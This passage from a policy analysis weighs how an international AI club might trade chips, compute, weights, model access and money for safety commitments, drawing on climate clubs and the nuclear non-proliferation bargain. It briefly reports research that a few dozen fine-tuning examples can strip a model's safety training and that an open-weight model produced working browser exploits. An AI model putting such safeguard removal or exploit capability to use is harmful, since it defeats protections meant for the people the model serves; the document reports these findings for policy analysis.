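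*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour 2024) estimates what a club could achieve in a fuller model of trade between many countries and industries. The club delivers between 33 and 68 per cent of the ideal reduction in carbon, depending on whether the founders are the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. Every country complies in each case, so the shortfall comes from obligations that are weaker than ideal. Taxes on the carbon in imports, without a club, deliver only 3.4 per cent. Iverson notes that the paper's method works only for clubs that everyone joins, so it cannot show what happens if only half the world joins.

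Together, the later models support Nordhaus's main claim that a penalty can hold together an agreement that would otherwise collapse. But in these models such an agreement is harder to start, because the founders have to be large economies, and either outsiders must not retaliate or the club must ask little enough of them that they prefer to comply.

### What governments have tried

The **Montreal Protocol**, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest real case. It required members to stop trading in those chemicals with states outside the treaty, and restricted trade in products containing them. A state that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and export markets. Under a minimum-participation clause, the treaty could take effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Every member of the United Nations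 eventually joined.

*Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy and social norms, attributes this success partly to the threat of trade restrictions, and Hagen and Schneider cite Barrett for a similar judgement. The threat's contribution is hard to measure because a threat that works is seldom carried out, which leaves few cases to study. From 1990 the treaty also had a fund through which rich members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Only a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. The case shows that a treaty with a trade penalty can reach universal membership, but the fund and the substitutes might have attracted many of the same states without the penalty.

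The **Climate Club** is named after Nordhaus's idea but adopts little of it. Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, proposed in 2022 that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, should become the core of an international club. It formally opened at the UN climate conference in December 2023 with 36 members. They discuss how to clean up heavy industry, work on common standards and help poorer members find support. The club has no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. Neither joining nor staying out has much consequence for a country, so the club's growth is not evidence that incentives work. Hovi and colleagues cite an earlier review of 17 climate clubs, which found them to be little more than forums for political dialogue.

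The **EU carbon border charge**, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, makes importers pay real money but does not create a club of member countries. It applies to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since 1 January 2026 they have owed a charge linked to the carbon price that European producers pay, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. In February 2027 they will start buying certificates to pay the charge on their 2026 imports.

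The charge gives foreign governments some reason to price carbon, because they would then collect money that otherwise goes to the EU. But it applies only to particular goods, whereas Nordhaus's tariff applies to all imports from non-members. Bourany (2024) describes the EU charge as a response to *carbon leakage*, in which production and its emissions move to countries with weaker rules. Nordhaus examined this kind of charge and expected it to do little to increase participation. For instance, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect those power stations. The 3.4 per cent estimate by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour is consistent with Nordhaus's expectation. Nobody can yet measure how many governments the European charge has persuaded to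 price carbon, since the first payments are still to come.

No government has tested Nordhaus's full design. Of the three arrangements, only the Montreal Protocol combined serious obligations with a penalty for staying outside.

### From tariffs to chips

Tariffs may be easier to match to the harm an outsider does than restrictions on chips and AI models. A club can set a tariff at 2 per cent or 6 per cent, aiming to cost an outsider roughly as much as the harm it does. In Nordhaus's model, with a social cost of carbon of $25, the United States does $16 billion of extra damage to others each year by staying out, and a 2 per cent tariff costs it $10 billion. Suppliers could ration chips or offer outsiders an older model, but they would not know how large to make the penalty because nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm that an unregulated AI industry does to other countries.

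A low tariff also benefits the states that impose it. A chip ban costs the supplier its sales, and members that make no chips gain nothing directly from it. The threat of a ban is therefore less believable than Nordhaus's tariff threat, especially if the outsider is a large customer.

The benefit of membership may also shrink as the club grows. Hovi and colleagues note that preferential access to a technology, unlike access to a market, is likely to lose value as more countries get it, because the competitive edge disappears. In the ten-state example, suppose the incentive is worth 5.4 to a state that finds no other members and falls by 0.4 for each member already inside. It then covers the shortfall of 3 for only the first seven states. The club is easy to start, since even the first state gains, but it stops at seven members. The effect should be strongest for states that want AI for military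 or commercial advantage, and weaker for uses such as hospital systems, which are no less useful when a neighbouring country has them too.

An incomplete club may also be a bigger problem for AI than for climate. Climate damage depends on total emissions, and Nordhaus's club of 13 regions achieves nearly all of the possible gain at a carbon price of $50. He warns that the analysis would change if damage became catastrophic beyond some threshold, because many combinations of countries could then keep the world below it and membership might never settle. If a single careless developer could cause a disaster, a club that left out two of the 15 regions might provide much less than 13/15 of the safety of a full club.

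Unlike a tariff, withholding chips directly reduces the danger from states that stay outside the club. A state without safety rules is less able to build a dangerous model if it cannot buy advanced chips, even if it never joins. The Montreal Protocol had the same advantage, since states outside the treaty had trouble buying the harmful chemicals, and this protected the ozone layer. But the Protocol's members were giving up the chemicals themselves, whereas members of a chip club would receive more chips as their reward. A state that joined and later cheated could keep that hardware, while one that cheated in a climate club would have gained a few years of cheaper exports.

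## The nuclear bargain: technology in exchange for restraint

For decades, governments have offered reactors and fuel to countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons, even though this help could also contribute to a weapons program. The recipient trains physicists and engineers who could work on a bomb, and its reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes a 1946 report to the US government, which concluded that atomic weapons needed the same industry and technology as the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

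### From a gift to a bargain

The exchange began as something close to a gift. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, US President Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, farming and electricity generation in countries short of power. Eisenhower did not ask the recipients to give up nuclear weapons, and he counted it as an advantage that the plan could start without a worldwide system of inspection. He also told the Assembly that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn how to build the bomb, so the United States was offering knowledge it did not expect to keep to itself for long.

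Since it opened in 1957, the IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear energy and applied *safeguards*, the inspections and accounts meant to reveal whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It never became the world's main store of nuclear fuel, and most nuclear trade ran through agreements between pairs of governments. By 1957 American officials saw nuclear exports as a source of influence. Miller cites a National Security Council report from that year which argued that American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' nuclear programmes in much the same way.

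The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 asked countries receiving nuclear technology to promise restraint in return. The official text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition, and any other country that joins must do so as a non-nuclear state. The treaty's minimum-participation clause required ratification by 40 states plus the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the three members it treated as essential, before the treaty could take effect.

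| Article | What members undertake |
| --- | --- |
| II | Non-nuclear states will not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. |
| III | Non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. All members export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. |
| IV | All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it will do so. |
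| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. |

The treaty defines non-nuclear states' obligations more exactly than their benefits. A non-nuclear state must bring its safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of starting negotiations, but Article IV specifies no quantity, price or date, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Article V promised members cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which enthusiasts imagined using to dig canals and harbours, but nobody ever supplied any.

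The treaty also did little to exclude outsiders. Members had to open all their peaceful nuclear material to inspectors. But suppliers read Article III as allowing a country outside the treaty to buy a reactor if it accepted safeguards on that reactor and its fuel. That country could keep inspectors out of everything it had built for itself. In Buchanan's terms, non-members could use the club good while accepting fewer obligations than members.

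### Supply with conditions

In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on guidelines rather than a treaty and apply them through their national export laws. According to Miller, the United States began in 1978 to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those supplied by other countries, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. By then the NPT had been in force for 22 years.

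Suppliers have leverage because few countries can run a nuclear power industry alone. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the light-water reactor, the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did all five countries whose firms build most of the world's reactors. A country with a light-water reactor has to import enriched uranium or learn to enrich it. Enrichment makes little economic sense for a small programme, so a country with a small programme invites suspicion if it attempts it.

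The United States sometimes asks for more than the group does. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes two cooperation agreements, one with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and a later one with Taiwan, in which the customer promised not to make nuclear fuel, a commitment known as the "Gold Standard". Both customers also relied on the United States for their security, so these agreements are weak evidence of what countries will give up for reactors alone.

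A supplier with strict terms may lose sales to one with looser terms. Miller notes that the American share of the nuclear market has shrunk substantially in recent decades, and cites other research finding that competition between exporters led to a "race to the bottom" in their standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group limits this competition by giving most exporters common rules.

### Did the technology buy restraint?

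Nuclear assistance can push a country either way. Let D be what the assistance would save a country that later tried to build a bomb, B the value of the future supplies it would lose if others caught it trying, and q the probability that they would catch it. The assistance discourages a weapons programme only if

qB > D.

Imported reactor fuel probably meets this condition. It is of little use for a bomb without further enrichment, and a power station that runs on it eventually stops without new deliveries. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, probably does not meet it, because the plant brings a country much closer to a bomb and makes it less dependent on the supplier.

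Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used statistical tests and case studies to examine whether peaceful nuclear assistance helps explain which countries seek and obtain nuclear weapons. He assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's own technical assistance, the closest thing to a benefit of the regime itself. They found that countries receiving help with the fuel cycle, the stages of making fuel and dealing with it after use, were more likely to seek weapons.

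These results suggest that D was often larger than qB, but assistance was not assigned at random. A country with dangerous neighbours has reason to want both a bomb and a powerful friend, and the friend may offer nuclear help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), which is based on the same agreements, found that suppliers mostly acted for strategic reasons, with very little support for the idea that nonproliferation guided them. If so, much of the assistance was never a reward for restraint, and its record is a poor test of what a conditional reward would do.

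Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same journal as his argument. Kroenig's own research linked proliferation to a narrower set of transfers, namely bomb designs and enrichment or reprocessing technology.

Miller disputes the link between nuclear power itself and nuclear weapons. He counts 28 countries that had a power reactor in operation or under construction by 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. He also compares countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, 0.17 per cent of countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme, against 0.25 per cent of those without one. If reactors under construction are included, the figures are 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without, which seems to support the link he disputes.

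These percentages depend on very few events. The 0.51 per cent represents only four new weapons programmes in 780 observations. When Miller allows for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a programme are about 1.4 times as high for countries with reactors, a difference he cannot distinguish from chance. In the same calculation, industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. Miller accepts that with so few cases his tests could miss a real effect. The results are evidence against nuclear power greatly raising the odds of a weapons programme, but they don't show that it prevents one.

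He also asks whether reactors help a country finish a bomb once it has started. Of nine countries that sought weapons while they had a nuclear power programme, four succeeded. Of eight that sought them without one, three succeeded. The comparison is fragile, since moving North Korea from the second group to the first changes the success rates to 50 per cent with a power programme and about 29 per cent without.

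Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such a country may have gained useful knowledge while having no power industry to lose, so its D is positive and its B is close to zero. A country with working reactors has much more to lose.

Miller gives two reasons, corresponding to q and B, why a nuclear power programme might discourage a country from seeking weapons. Foreign contracts, visible buildings and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to notice, and sanctions can cut off fuel and parts. Countries that want a bomb therefore have reason to avoid the civilian route. In 1983 the US Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on a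 foreign reactor. Iraq later acquired enrichment technology largely in secret.

### Other reasons not to build a bomb

Some of the 28 countries on Miller's list may have refrained because a superpower protected them. West Germany and Japan had American guarantees, and East Germany had Soviet ones. But guarantees can't explain every case, since Sweden and Finland had none and Miller considers both to have faced threatening surroundings.

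Other countries may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Only four of the 28, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, seriously considered building one. Most of the others gave up little by accepting Article II, so a modest benefit, or none, could have been enough to make them join. The NPT's nearly universal membership is therefore weaker evidence for membership incentives than it looks. Miller counts Argentina as having pursued the bomb, but scholars still disagree about whether it ever intended to build one.

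Pressure from the great powers may also explain why states joined the nonproliferation regime. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a formal model and historical evidence to argue that the regime rested on collusion between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to stop their own allies from arming if the other did the same. On this account, sharing technology made the arrangement easier to accept, but the superpowers' enforcement sustained it. Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives inducements a larger role in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), arguing that the United States used diplomacy, rewards and coercion to bring states into the regime, and that the states closest to it politically needed the least persuasion.

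In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller studied the threat of sanctions using data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and a record of American sanctions. Sanctions had a poor record against countries that already had weapons programmes. But after Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start a programme. The countries that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so the sanctions America imposed tended to fail. As with the Montreal Protocol, threats that worked rarely had to be carried out, so they left few cases to study.

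Both kinds of pressure may be weakening. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World* predicts that sanctions will become less effective as countries find ways round them and American financial dominance declines. The Quincy Institute says that cooperation between the superpowers helped drive nuclear security for several decades, but that Russia and China have since become spoilers.

### Taiwan and South Korea

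Taiwan and South Korea both started nuclear weapons programmes and later gave them up. Taiwan feared China, which had tested a bomb in 1964. South Korea began its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. Both governments then tried to import reprocessing technology, saying it was for their nuclear power programmes.

The United States intervened in both cases. It threatened to hold up support for South Korea's power reactors and warned that the wider relationship was at risk. In 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. That same year, Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing. In 1988, after a scientist defected with evidence of continuing weapons work, American officials made Taiwan close a research reactor.

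Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970 and South Korea did so in 1975, so membership alone did not end either country's weapons programme. The threat of losing American support mattered more. Both countries depended on the United States for reactors, fuel and protection against a hostile neighbour. Because the United States threatened several of these losses at once, it is impossible to tell from these cases whether the threat to nuclear supplies would have been enough. The cases do show that a country can become dependent on foreign supplies after it becomes interested in weapons, since both began building power reactors after their weapons programmes had started.

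### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor. Construction of that reactor never began. According to Miller, North Korea had been secretly building a different reactor since 1980 and did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency's analysts concluded that North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

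Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea then froze its plutonium programme in exchange for a promise of light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons material. The consortium that made the promise, led by the United States, did not begin building the first reactor until 2002, and construction stopped the following year.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It had also announced a withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it just before the three-month notice period ended, so it now claimed it did not have to wait another three months. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that the IAEA's board declared North Korea in further non-compliance in February and referred the matter to the Security Council. The treaty's members had still issued no joint statement on the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear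 weapon in 2006.

North Korea's case meets almost none of the conditions for a successful bargain. Inspectors arrived late, so q was low for years. The promised reactors never produced power, so B was small when North Korea left. Leaving also let it escape punishment for cheating, and it had little trade or foreign help left to lose by doing so.

### India's exemption

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. India tested more weapons in 1998. Under the 1992 rule, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could not sell it reactors or fuel because it would not open all its facilities to inspectors. In 2005 the American and Indian governments announced a deal to end this exclusion. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted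 India from the rule.

In the terms of the ten-state example, the exemption gave an outsider the membership benefit without the main obligation. Non-nuclear members had given up the bomb, while India kept its weapons and left some of its power reactors closed to inspectors. Supporters argued, with some justification, that the exemption put more reactors under inspection and that India was never going to disarm. China meanwhile continued to supply reactors to Pakistan, which had no exemption, and argued that an older agreement covered the sales.

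No member left the treaty in response to India's exemption, which fits the view that most had reasons for restraint besides access to technology. But the exemption makes the threat of exclusion less believable. India was a large potential customer, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. Members of an AI regime would be similarly tempted to exempt a large country that refused the rules, and a government considering membership would have reason to wait for better terms.

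### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Advanced chips resemble nuclear technology in ways that favour a bargain, and they have even fewer suppliers. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas only one to three firms carry out many steps in the AI supply chain. A small group of suppliers should find it easier to agree on conditions and enforce them. Frontier training also needs large data centres, which outsiders can notice, as they can power reactors.

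Unlike reactor fuel, chips keep working after deliveries stop, unless they have a built-in way to be disabled. In the inequality above, a large delivery of chips therefore resembles a reprocessing plant more than fuel, because D is high from the start and B depends on how soon the country needs replacements.

O'Keefe, whose proposal borrows from the nuclear bargain, thinks the most glaring difference between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is the range of civilian uses. Few countries have much peaceful use for highly enriched uranium, and Miller counted only 31 with working nuclear power programmes. A country without one lost little if exporters refused to sell it a reactor. Almost every country has hospitals, schools and businesses that could use AI, so access to chips should attract more states than access to reactors did. For the same reason, denying chips would do more harm to people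 who pose no danger, cost suppliers more sales and give excluded states a stronger motive to find a substitute.

The wider use of chips also makes inspection harder. Reactor fuel usually contains only a few per cent of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same chips can run a hospital's records system or train a dangerous model, so an inspector would have to find out how many chips worked together, for how long and on what. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop and that AI will need new methods.

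States would also be giving up something different. Article II of the NPT requires countries without nuclear weapons to forgo them, but most of those governments were not trying to build them, and they remain free to develop nuclear power. Safety obligations on frontier AI would apply to a product that governments want for their economies and armed forces. These obligations could be milder than a ban, but they would fall mostly on the states with the most advanced developers. The NPT, by contrast, let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons and required them only to negotiate on disarmament, so its record is mainly evidence about how suppliers can influence their customers.

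Finally, AI models can be copied, unlike uranium. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that countries without advanced chips can download smaller open-weight models and run them on ordinary servers. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that a country with fairly modest skills could build centrifuges by itself, without a reactor and with little risk of detection. Such a country no longer needed the suppliers whose conditions were meant to restrain it. Chip suppliers would likewise lose their influence if developers learned to build dangerous models with published weights and ordinary hardware.

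## Which AI benefits can be offered and withheld

Nuclear suppliers traded mainly in reactors and fuel. An AI club could offer advanced chips, rented compute, model weights, remote access to models, safety and security know-how, or money and services paid for by AI profits. Suppliers control some of these goods much better than others, so the same four questions apply to each one:

- Can suppliers keep it from outsiders at a tolerable cost?
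- How much do states want it, beyond what they could get without joining?
- Does the benefit stop when the supplier stops providing it?
- Does granting it help anyone build or misuse a dangerous system?

A club can keep its members even if outsiders get some of its benefits. In the ten-state example, membership was worth 5.4 to a state with nine partners and had to be worth at least 3. If outsiders can get a share s of the benefit, the value of membership falls to 5.4(1 − s), which is still at least 3 as long as s is no more than about 0.44.

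*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible benefits by the stage of AI development they come from. Governments and companies can share the resources used to build a model, such as compute, data, skilled people and training methods. They can share access to the finished model, through an application, an API or published weights. Or they can share the financial proceeds, through cash, company shares or a global fund. The paper's reasons for sharing include a safety bargain, economic growth in poorer countries and "technological self-determination", a country's ability to develop and regulate technology for itself. A government that wants self-determination will dislike any benefit that a foreign supplier can switch off.

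### Chips

The supply chain for advanced chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia in the United States dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Dennis and colleagues cite ASML and Nvidia as examples of single companies that control a chokepoint. But to restrict chip technology, the United States has had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a chip club would need at least five governments to agree on what outsiders may buy.

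Smugglers still get some chips through. Gomes cites a case that the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025, in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or about 1 per cent of the 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips that the United Arab Emirates would be allowed to import each year under an American deal described in CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). This was only one network, so the total number of smuggled chips cannot be estimated from it.

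Analysts disagree about how much such leaks matter. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and gaps in enforcement are only part of the problem, because AI has outgrown a policy focused on hardware. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argued that imperfect controls can still work by raising China's costs and delaying its progress.

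Whether a club can effectively withhold chips depends on what the outsider wants to do with them. A few thousand smuggled chips could support a modest national AI industry, but Belfield thought that the largest training runs of 2030 might need tens of millions of chips like the H100. Smugglers would struggle to supply that many. But CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to one-eighth in two years, so chip controls that keep a dangerous capability from outsiders today may not do so for long.

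Suppliers also have little control over chips after delivery. The United States set conditions on sales of the H200 to China, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that these are difficult to audit or enforce once the chips are there. A bill before Congress in April 2026 would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations. This would help suppliers detect a diversion but not recover the chips.

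Chips are in great demand partly because a country can use them for almost any kind of AI work, including training frontier models. To limit the danger from frontier training, CNAS suggests giving partner countries "subfrontier" amounts of compute while keeping the largest training sites in the United States and its closest allies. But the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, which weakens this limit too. A country allowed one-eighth of the compute behind today's best model could train an equally capable one in two years. More advanced models would exist by then, but a model that is dangerous today would probably still be dangerous unless defences had improved.

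### Rented compute

A supplier can keep its chips at home and rent out their processing power over the internet. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two forms of rental. Infrastructure rental gives customers direct use of the hardware, which suits skilled developers who want to train their own models. Platform rental includes ready-made tools and suits people who want to build applications without managing the machines. The provider can later reduce or withdraw either benefit.

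Renting also gives the supplier a chance to detect misuse. Dennis and colleagues note that cloud companies could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model on shared compute. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 essay on what the United States could offer in return for safety commitments, suggests a stricter arrangement in which customers may run existing models but not train new ones. That would be much safer than exporting chips if the supplier could tell training from ordinary use.

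A company that cannot import chips may be able to rent the same ones in a third country. There is less evidence on how well suppliers can exclude outsiders from rented compute than on smuggling. Gomes cites Sastry and colleagues, who list both cloud access and smuggling as short-term ways around chip controls, but Gomes gives no figure for the scale of cloud access. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the United States has extended its controls from physical chips to related computing, and that uneven enforcement among allies remains a weakness.

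Outsiders may also be able to rent computing power from China. In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions, or groups of data centres, that offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. The United States and China had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. An American-led club could therefore deny a state that refused its terms access to many data centres, but not to China's.

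Rented compute is less attractive because the supplier can withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that has planned around a shared benefit may end up more vulnerable if the supplier withdraws it. A government may reasonably accept rented compute for research but refuse to run its tax system or hospitals on it. CNAS reports that even close American allies have been calling for compute from outside the United States.

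### Model weights

Giving a state the weights of a frontier model would be more dangerous than renting it compute, and harder to undo. The state could copy the weights, run the model without supervision and change how it behaves. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten specially designed training examples, costing less than $0.20 in total, compromised a model's safety training. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples could still remove such safeguards in a few minutes.

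Sharing weights also makes theft more likely, because each recipient becomes another target. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing the file to a thief in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft among 20 holders that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. After a single theft, the club can no longer exclude outsiders, since the thief can pass on copies. Belfield thought that companies might need help from their national intelligence agencies to protect weights from a hostile state. Many of the club's smaller members would have no comparable help.

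States that receive no weights from the club can download open-weight models. How much the club can still offer therefore depends on how far these models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

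Another measure gives much the same result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in June 2026 scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. When progress is fast, a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability.

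These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to seven or eight months than four. The private results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the original.

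Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where much of the danger lies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A state that wants AI for offices and schools therefore waits less time for a free substitute than one that wants it for hacking. This is awkward for a club, because it would be reluctant to give its own members the capability it can withhold longest.

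An open-weight model can be dangerous even when it trails the frontier. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The club may not be able to withhold open-weight models from outsiders. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. An American-led club could persuade its own developers to keep their weights private, but outsiders would still have these models for as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them.

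### Remote access and distillation

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to make remote access safer. A supplier could filter dangerous answers, monitor what users ask, limit how fast the model runs, or offer a narrow model for a field such as healthcare instead of a general one. It could also offer a model one to three generations behind its best.

An older model may no longer be much of a reward, though. Open-weight models are so close behind the frontier that a state offered the previous generation could often download something as good, although it would need its own hardware to run it. To give states a reason to join, the club would have to offer something close to the frontier.

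Companies already sell remote access widely. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were each unavailable in only six to nine countries. A club that limited this access to members would take away something most states already have, so they would probably see it as a penalty. The club could avoid this by instead offering only members a model not on general sale, higher usage limits or a lower price. Customers in excluded countries can sometimes disguise their location or buy through an intermediary, so exclusion would require checking who the users are.

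Remote access is also vulnerable to *distillation*, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and uses the answers to train its own model to respond similarly. The developer doesn't need the original model's weights. The new model may not match the original in everything, but its developer avoids much of the work of discovering how to get good answers.

The best-known suspected case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well. CNAS reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by distilling o1 or through informal conversations with people in Silicon Valley. This is unconfirmed, and DeepSeek also made real improvements in efficiency. Still, a member with generous access to a model could use it to build a competitor, and would keep whatever it had learned if the supplier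 later cut off its access.

A supplier can watch for accounts that send suspiciously large or systematic sets of questions, and limit how many each can ask. But a hospital network or a national school system would also send millions of questions, and tight limits would make the service less useful to it. Distillation weakens exclusion more slowly than theft does, because a thief gets the whole model at once, while a distiller first needs access to the model and then needs time and compute to train its own on the answers.

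### Know-how, money and services

Safety know-how includes methods for testing models, help in protecting weights, and warnings about newly discovered weaknesses. It can reward a state for joining and help it meet its obligations. But it is a poor membership benefit because members would rarely want to withhold it. A developer outside the club that does not know how to test its model is a danger to members too. Dennis and colleagues mention a precedent in space, where the United States shares tracking data even with China so that satellites don't collide.

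Early warnings about security flaws might be an exception. In Epoch AI's Firefox tests, the danger came after a fix was published but before it reached users. A club could alert its members to a flaw before anyone published the fix, and stop alerting a state that left. Those warnings would be valuable, but a careless or hostile member could expose everyone else to attack.

Money is the easiest benefit to withhold. A supplier can pay one country without paying its neighbour, and can stop future payments at any time. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more than the same amount spent on chips or software, since they can use it for whatever they need most. That freedom also creates a small risk that a recipient will spend the money on chips. Unlike cash, services that many members use together, such as a system for diagnosing disease, could be club goods.

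The money could come from companies or governments. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. Companies might promise this more willingly while such profits were still unlikely, but their shareholders could resist when payment came due. Governments could instead tax AI profits, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Their record on foreign aid is discouraging, however, as Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

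Money would also do little to influence rich states. The American partnership with Saudi Arabia included more than $80 billion in cross-border AI investment, according to CNAS. A fund large enough to matter to a government involved in deals of that size would need far more than aid budgets usually provide.

### States without data centres

A state with no data centres has little immediate use for a shipment of advanced chips. It would also need reliable electricity, fast internet connections and people who could run the equipment. Dennis and colleagues warn that one of these resources is often of little use without the others. Of the options they list, the best suited to such a state are remote access to models, platform rental with ready-made tools, and money or subsidised services.

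Price and internet access still limit what these options can do. In early 2025, a month of moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was about 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so subsidies may matter less in future. But cheaper models do not help the third or so of the world's population without reliable internet access. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with digital infrastructure and applications for public needs such as health and farming, which carry little risk.

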